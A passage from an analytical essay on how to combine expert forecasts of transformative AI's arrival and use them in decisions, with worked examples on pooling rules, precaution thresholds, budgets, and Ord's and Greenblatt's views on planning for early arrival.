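| B | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 10% | 18% |

B and C give the same overall forecast, but B disagrees with A about the pace of AI research, and C disagrees with A about what happens afterwards. Evidence about the pace of progress could lead A and B to agree by 2030, but it would not settle the disagreement between A and C.

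Karger and colleagues used this design for economic forecasts. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. Experts disagreed about long-run outcomes mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. Under rapid progress, for example, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Forecasts of arrival dates could differ mainly for the same reason when the milestone is defined by AI's effect on the world, but finding out would require a survey with conditional questions.

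Karger and colleagues also used the design to catch some careless answers. They checked whether each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and whether their overall forecast was consistent with their scenario forecasts, and invited anyone who failed a check to revise their answers. The revisions made little difference to the group's forecasts, which suggests that errors of this kind mostly cancel out in a group.

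To test whether replies are skewed, organisers could offer much higher pay to a random subset of invitees. If that group replied more often and gave later dates, people who usually ignore the survey probably expect transformative AI to arrive later than those who answer it. The comparison would also detect skew from traits that nobody had thought to record.

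## Which forecast a decision needs

Different decisions depend on different parts of the arrival curve, and often not on the median. Three of the four ways of combining the early and late experts give a median of 15 years but different chances of arrival within 5 years: 26% with the linear pool, 14% with the average of log years and 11% with the average of odds. An official who hears only the median can't tell these three forecasts apart. The fourth way, averaging plain years, gives a median of 25 years and a 5% chance of arrival within 5 years.

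### A precaution, a long project and a budget

Suppose a government agency can spend $15 million on emergency plans. The plans would prevent $100 million of damage if transformative AI arrives within 5 years, and would be obsolete after that. If the chance of arrival in that time is *p*, the plans prevent an expected $100 million × *p* of damage, so they are worth funding when *p* is above 15%. In general, the threshold probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the damage it would prevent.

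At 15%, the agency buys the plans only if it uses the linear pool. At other prices, the choice of rule may not matter:

| Cost of the plans | Pooling rules that favour buying them |
| --- | --- |
| Under $5 million | All four |
| $5–11 million | All except averaging years |
| $11–14 million | Linear pool and averaging log years |
| $14–26 million | Linear pool only |
| Over $26 million | None |

Even at a price between $5 million and $26 million, a wrong decision can cost little. If the agency pays $15 million for the plans and the right probability was 14%, it loses only about $1 million in expectation. If the right probability was 5%, it loses about $10 million. If it doesn't buy the plans and the right probability was 26%, it misses an expected gain of $11 million.

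The organisers of a long project need to know the chance that they will finish before transformative AI arrives. For a five-year project, that chance is 74% with the linear pool, 86% when averaging log years, 89% when averaging odds and 95% when averaging plain years. The rules differ fivefold on the chance of early arrival, but they change this project's expected value by less than 30%, so its organisers can mostly ignore the argument about pooling. The choice of rule matters more when a project is unlikely to finish in time. A 45-year project has a 26% chance of finishing first with the linear pool and an 11% chance with the average of odds.

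Spreading a budget over many years requires the whole curve. Suppose a foundation has $100 million for the next 20 years, divided into four five-year periods, and each period's work is useful only if AI arrives after the period ends. Suppose also that each doubling of a period's budget adds the same amount of value. If *S*ᵢ is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by the end of period *i* and *x*ᵢ is that period's budget, the foundation wants to maximise

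*S*₁ log *x*₁ + *S*₂ log *x*₂ + *S*₃ log *x*₃ + *S*₄ log *x*₄

An extra dollar in period *i* adds *S*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. The best split makes this equal in every period, so each budget should be proportional to *S*ᵢ. With the linear pool, the four chances *S*ᵢ are 74%, 59%, 50% and 44%, so the budgets are $33 million, $26 million, $22 million and $19 million. Under the other rules, the first period gets between $31 million and $37 million, so this decision hardly depends on the rule either.

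### Treating the median as a deadline

A foundation that planned only for the median year would spend all its money in the first 15 years. It would have nothing left for the last period, although the linear pool gives a 44% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by the end of that period.

The same mistake can distort the choice between projects. Suppose one project takes 14 years and is worth $10 million if it finishes before AI arrives, while another takes 16 years and is worth $20 million if it does. Under the linear pool, the shorter project has a 52% chance of finishing in time and an expected value of $5.2 million, while the longer one has a 49% chance and an expected value of $9.7 million. Someone who treats year 15 as a deadline would reject the longer project despite its higher expected value.

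Planning for the median also leaves people unprepared for early arrival. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares governments to a town near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start on the earthworks, in case there is time to finish them. The mayor would be making a serious mistake to pick whichever date was more convenient and justify it by saying that some experts found it credible.

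### The decision argument for the linear pool

An agency that needs a single curve has a good reason to use the linear pool. If everyone agrees on how good or bad each outcome would be, the pool's expected value for any option equals the average of the experts' expected values.

The early expert puts the chance of arrival within 5 years at 50%, and so expects a net gain of $35 million from the $15 million plans. The late expert puts it at 1.4% and expects a net loss of $13.6 million. The average of the two is a gain of $10.7 million, the same figure that results from using the linear pool's probability of 25.7%.

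So if every expert prefers one option to another, a decision-maker who uses the linear pool will too. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) use a theorem by Philippe Mongin to show that no other rule that produces a single set of probabilities can guarantee this.

The earlier example with three periods, in which both experts gave period 2 a 30% chance, shows how other rules fail. Suppose a measure costs $34 million and prevents $100 million of damage if AI arrives in period 2. Both experts expect it to lose $4 million. But the logarithmic pool gives period 2 a 38% chance, and averaging odds on the cumulative curves gives it 42%, so an agency that used either rule would buy the measure even though both experts would reject it.

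This can't happen with a single yes-or-no event, because any probability between the experts' answers is a linear pool with some weights. A linear pool would match the 11% from averaging odds if the early expert had 19% of the weight. For arrival within 45 years, though, averaging odds gives 89%, and a linear pool would match that if the same expert had 81% of the weight. No fixed weights produce both figures, so the agency would in effect trust the early expert more for some dates than for others.

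The argument depends on shared values. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two friends deciding whether to see a film that is either a nature documentary or a heist story. One likes documentaries, hates heists and is 75% sure the film is a documentary. The other likes heists, hates documentaries and is 75% sure it is a heist story. Each expects to enjoy it. But if they average their beliefs to 50%, each should expect to dislike it, because both hate the wrong film more than they like the right one. Policymakers who disagree about how bad it would be for transformative AI to arrive before they are prepared can face the same kind of reversal, and no method of pooling probabilities prevents every case.

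It isn't obvious that a group should always follow a unanimous preference. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2001) gives the example of two men who agree to fight a duel because each is more than 90% sure he will win. At least one of them must be wrong, so their agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel. The paper would require society to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. This weaker requirement still makes society's beliefs a weighted average of people's beliefs, though some weights may be negative.

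In the three-period example, both experts give period 2 a 30% chance, so the weaker requirement still applies and the agency should still reject the measure. But their reasons are opposite, since one expects AI sooner and the other later. Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) warn in *Disagreement Aversion* that unanimity among experts can be spurious when they disagree about the underlying reasons. As noted earlier, period 2 deserves more than 30% if both experts' reasons are sound.

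### When the average misstates the evidence

A deeper objection is that the average of the experts' probabilities may not be what their combined evidence supports. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to reach the truth. One of their reasons is that a linear pool doesn't account for experts with separate evidence knowing more together than any of them does alone. Extremizing tries to fix this problem.

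Dietrich and List recommend the logarithmic pool when experts have the same information but interpret it differently. When each expert has private information, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In an example from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025), you give an event a 40% probability and a newspaper columnist gives it 80%. Linear pooling gives 60%, while multiplicative pooling gives 73%.

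Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate the choice of pooling method with a coin of unknown bias. One person sees 20 heads in 100 tosses, and another sees 80 heads in 200 different tosses, for a total of 100 heads in 300. The logarithmic pool treats this evidence as only 50 heads in 150 tosses, so the combined forecast is less certain than it should be. Multiplicative pooling uses all 300 tosses, but if the two people started with the same beliefs about the coin, it counts those beliefs twice.

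As with extremizing, correcting for this requires knowing the experts' starting beliefs. If the early and late experts started from the same probability of arrival within 5 years, the right combination multiplies their odds and divides by the starting odds:

| Shared starting probability | Combined chance within 5 years |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2% | 41% |

The $15 million plans are worth buying if the experts' starting probability was below about 7%. The linear pool's 26% could be much too high or much too low depending on that starting probability, which arrival surveys don't collect. AI researchers share much of their evidence, so this calculation would exaggerate the effect for most real panels.

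Averaging has another theoretical weakness. Suppose an official with no opinion of her own would adopt the probability given by either of two experts if she heard only from that expert, and the average if she heard from both. Elkin and Pettigrew report that no coherent prior beliefs would lead her to respond in all three ways if she thinks the experts might disagree. Many other pooling rules have the same problem, so this weakness isn't much reason to switch to one of them.

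She would still do better to average the forecasts than to choose an expert at random. The linear pool's Brier score is 0.06 better than the experts' average score whether or not AI arrives within 5 years, and only equal averaging guarantees such an improvement. If she can talk to the experts, she should ask for their reasons and try to combine their evidence. If she has only their probabilities, the linear pool is the better default.

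### Acting on a range of curves

An agency that doesn't trust any single rule can keep several curves and look for options that do well on all of them. *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (2022) applies this approach to research spending, using several economic models and expert surveys. Its test, called belief dominance, rules out an option only if another does better under every plausible set of beliefs. The argument for this approach is that averaging hides disagreement and leaves decision-makers with less flexibility.

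Suppose the agency could also buy a basic version of the plans, which costs $1 million and prevents 30% of the damage. The table gives each option's expected total cost in millions of dollars, including any damage it doesn't prevent.

| Option | Linear pool | Log years | Odds | Plain years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full plans | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Basic plans | 19.0 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
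| No plans | 25.7 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 5.4 |

The basic plans are better than no plans on every curve, so the agency can rule out inaction without settling how to pool the forecasts. But belief dominance can't determine whether it should choose the basic or the full plans.

The agency could choose by comparing worst cases. *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions* (Crès, Gilboa and Vieille, 2010) studies a decision-maker who considers a set of possible weights for the experts and picks the option with the best worst-case expected value. Across these four curves, the worst expected cost is $15 million for the full plans, $19 million for the basic ones and $25.7 million for none, so the agency buys the full plans. In effect, it acts on the linear pool and ignores the other three curves. If the right probability is 5%, it spends $15 million to avoid $5 million of expected damage.

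Caution can also be a reason to spend less. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a couple buying a used car, which one of them values at $9,999 and the other at $6,000. They compromise on $8,000 and then learn that the car is worth at most $6,000. A group that wanted to avoid overpaying would pay no more than its most pessimistic member would. If the agency's main concern is wasting money in this way, it should pay at most $5 million for the full version of the plans, because that is what the full version is worth on the least alarming curve. If it is more concerned about failing to prevent damage and minimizes its worst total cost, it would pay up to $26 million rather than do nothing.

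A range is also useless if it is too wide. An agency that kept every ESPAI respondent's curve for the automation of all occupations could rule out almost nothing. Athanasoglou and Bosetti (2014) limit the range to distributions within a set distance of the equally weighted average, so their method is a structured form of sensitivity analysis. They applied it to a survey of solar energy experts and found that accounting for disagreement strengthened the case for investing more in research. A range around the linear pool is a sensible check for arrival forecasts too, but someone still has to choose its width.

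### Ord and Greenblatt on planning for early arrival

The choice of how to plan for AI can depend heavily on something other than the forecast. Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave nearly everyone with a broad distribution over arrival dates. He wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety neglect projects that take five years or more to produce results.

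Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. In the interview with Wiblin, he adds that a project could lose half its expected value this way and still be the right choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives. An author whose book comes too late may feel foolish, but writing it could still have been a good decision.

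Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with many of Ord's points but thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He expects work to achieve more if AI comes soon, because fewer people will have prepared, the risks will be greater and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. He also thinks such work stays fairly useful if AI comes later, while work designed for late arrival transfers less well. His probabilities are higher too. He gives the full automation of AI research maybe a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. (That is a different milestone from Ord's, which requires AI that could take over the world and is doubling the pace of scientific progress.)

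Suppose a five-year project is worth 1 if AI arrives after it ends and 0 otherwise. The table shows the value that work aimed at early arrival must have, if AI arrives within five years, to be the better choice.

| Chance of arrival within 5 years | If the work is worthless after late arrival | If it is worth 0.5 after late arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (Greenblatt) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 26% (two experts, linear pool) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
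| 20% (Ord) | 4 | 2 |
| 5% (two experts, averaging years) | 18 | 9 |

If the work is worthless after late arrival, Ord's and Greenblatt's probabilities lead to different decisions only when its value after early arrival is between 1 and 4. At a value of 5, both favour the work, and at 0.5, both favour the long project. Accounting for Greenblatt's point about transfer lowers that range to between 0.5 and 2, and accounting for Ord's point about projects with 10 times the impact raises it tenfold.

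Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate the payoffs separately. It compares the "leverage", or expected impact, of work if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, and two Forethought researchers estimated that the future would be 29% or 54% more valuable with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 one. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

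The note concludes that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that bar, but that funders probably have more leverage around 2035, since large sums take time to spend well. For work on making the future better if there is no takeover, it tentatively favours even later dates, such as 2045. Greenblatt says the argument based on this type of work is the counterargument he finds most sympathetic, though it doesn't convince him. The note's estimates are rough guesses, and it says that making them on a different day could have changed the ranking.

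A better arrival forecast would settle only part of this dispute, because Ord and Greenblatt could agree on every date and still give different advice. The same forecast can also justify different choices for a researcher, a funder and an author. Ord therefore prefers a portfolio in which different people specialise in different arrival dates, as long as somebody covers each plausible one.

### A report for readers with different stakes

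A survey can't know its readers' costs and benefits, but it can give them the probabilities they need. A report on the two experts could look like this:

| Years from now | Linear pool | Range across the four rules | Early expert | Late expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9% | 0.6–9% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 26% | 5–26% | 50% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 18–41% | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 56% | 41–63% | 92% | 21% |
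| 45 | 74% | 72–89% | 99% | 50% |
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The organisers would print above the table the exact question, any conditions, the survey date, the response rate and the results for each question format. In a large survey, the quartiles of the respondents' probabilities would replace the last two columns. The "never" row contains zeros only because both experts' curves are log-normal.

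Readers can then use the table in three steps:

1. Choose the date that matters to the decision.
2. Work out the probability at which the decision would change. For a precaution, this is its cost divided by the damage it would prevent.
3. Check whether that probability falls inside the range across the rules.

The 15% threshold for the agency's $15 million plans falls inside the 5-year row's range of 5–26%, so the agency should look for a cheaper version or ask the experts for their reasons before it commits the money. If the plans cost $3 million, it could buy them without further study. An author planning a book that takes five years can subtract the same row from 100% to get a 74–95% chance of finishing in time. If her next-best option is worth half as much as the book and delivers its value immediately, she should write the book whichever rule she trusts. For a university planning a ten-year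 research programme, the next row gives a 59–82% chance of finishing in time.

Readers may need to adjust the date, because the survey's milestone might not be the event that ends their project. If the author thinks her book would stop mattering two years before the milestone, she needs arrival to be at least seven years away. The linear pool gives that a 67% chance, down from 74% for the unadjusted date. The organisers should therefore publish the full curve, so that readers can look up dates between the rows.

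They should also publish the anonymised individual answers so that readers can choose their own weights. An official who trusts the late expert more could work out that the $15 million plans are worth buying only if the early expert gets at least 28% of the weight.
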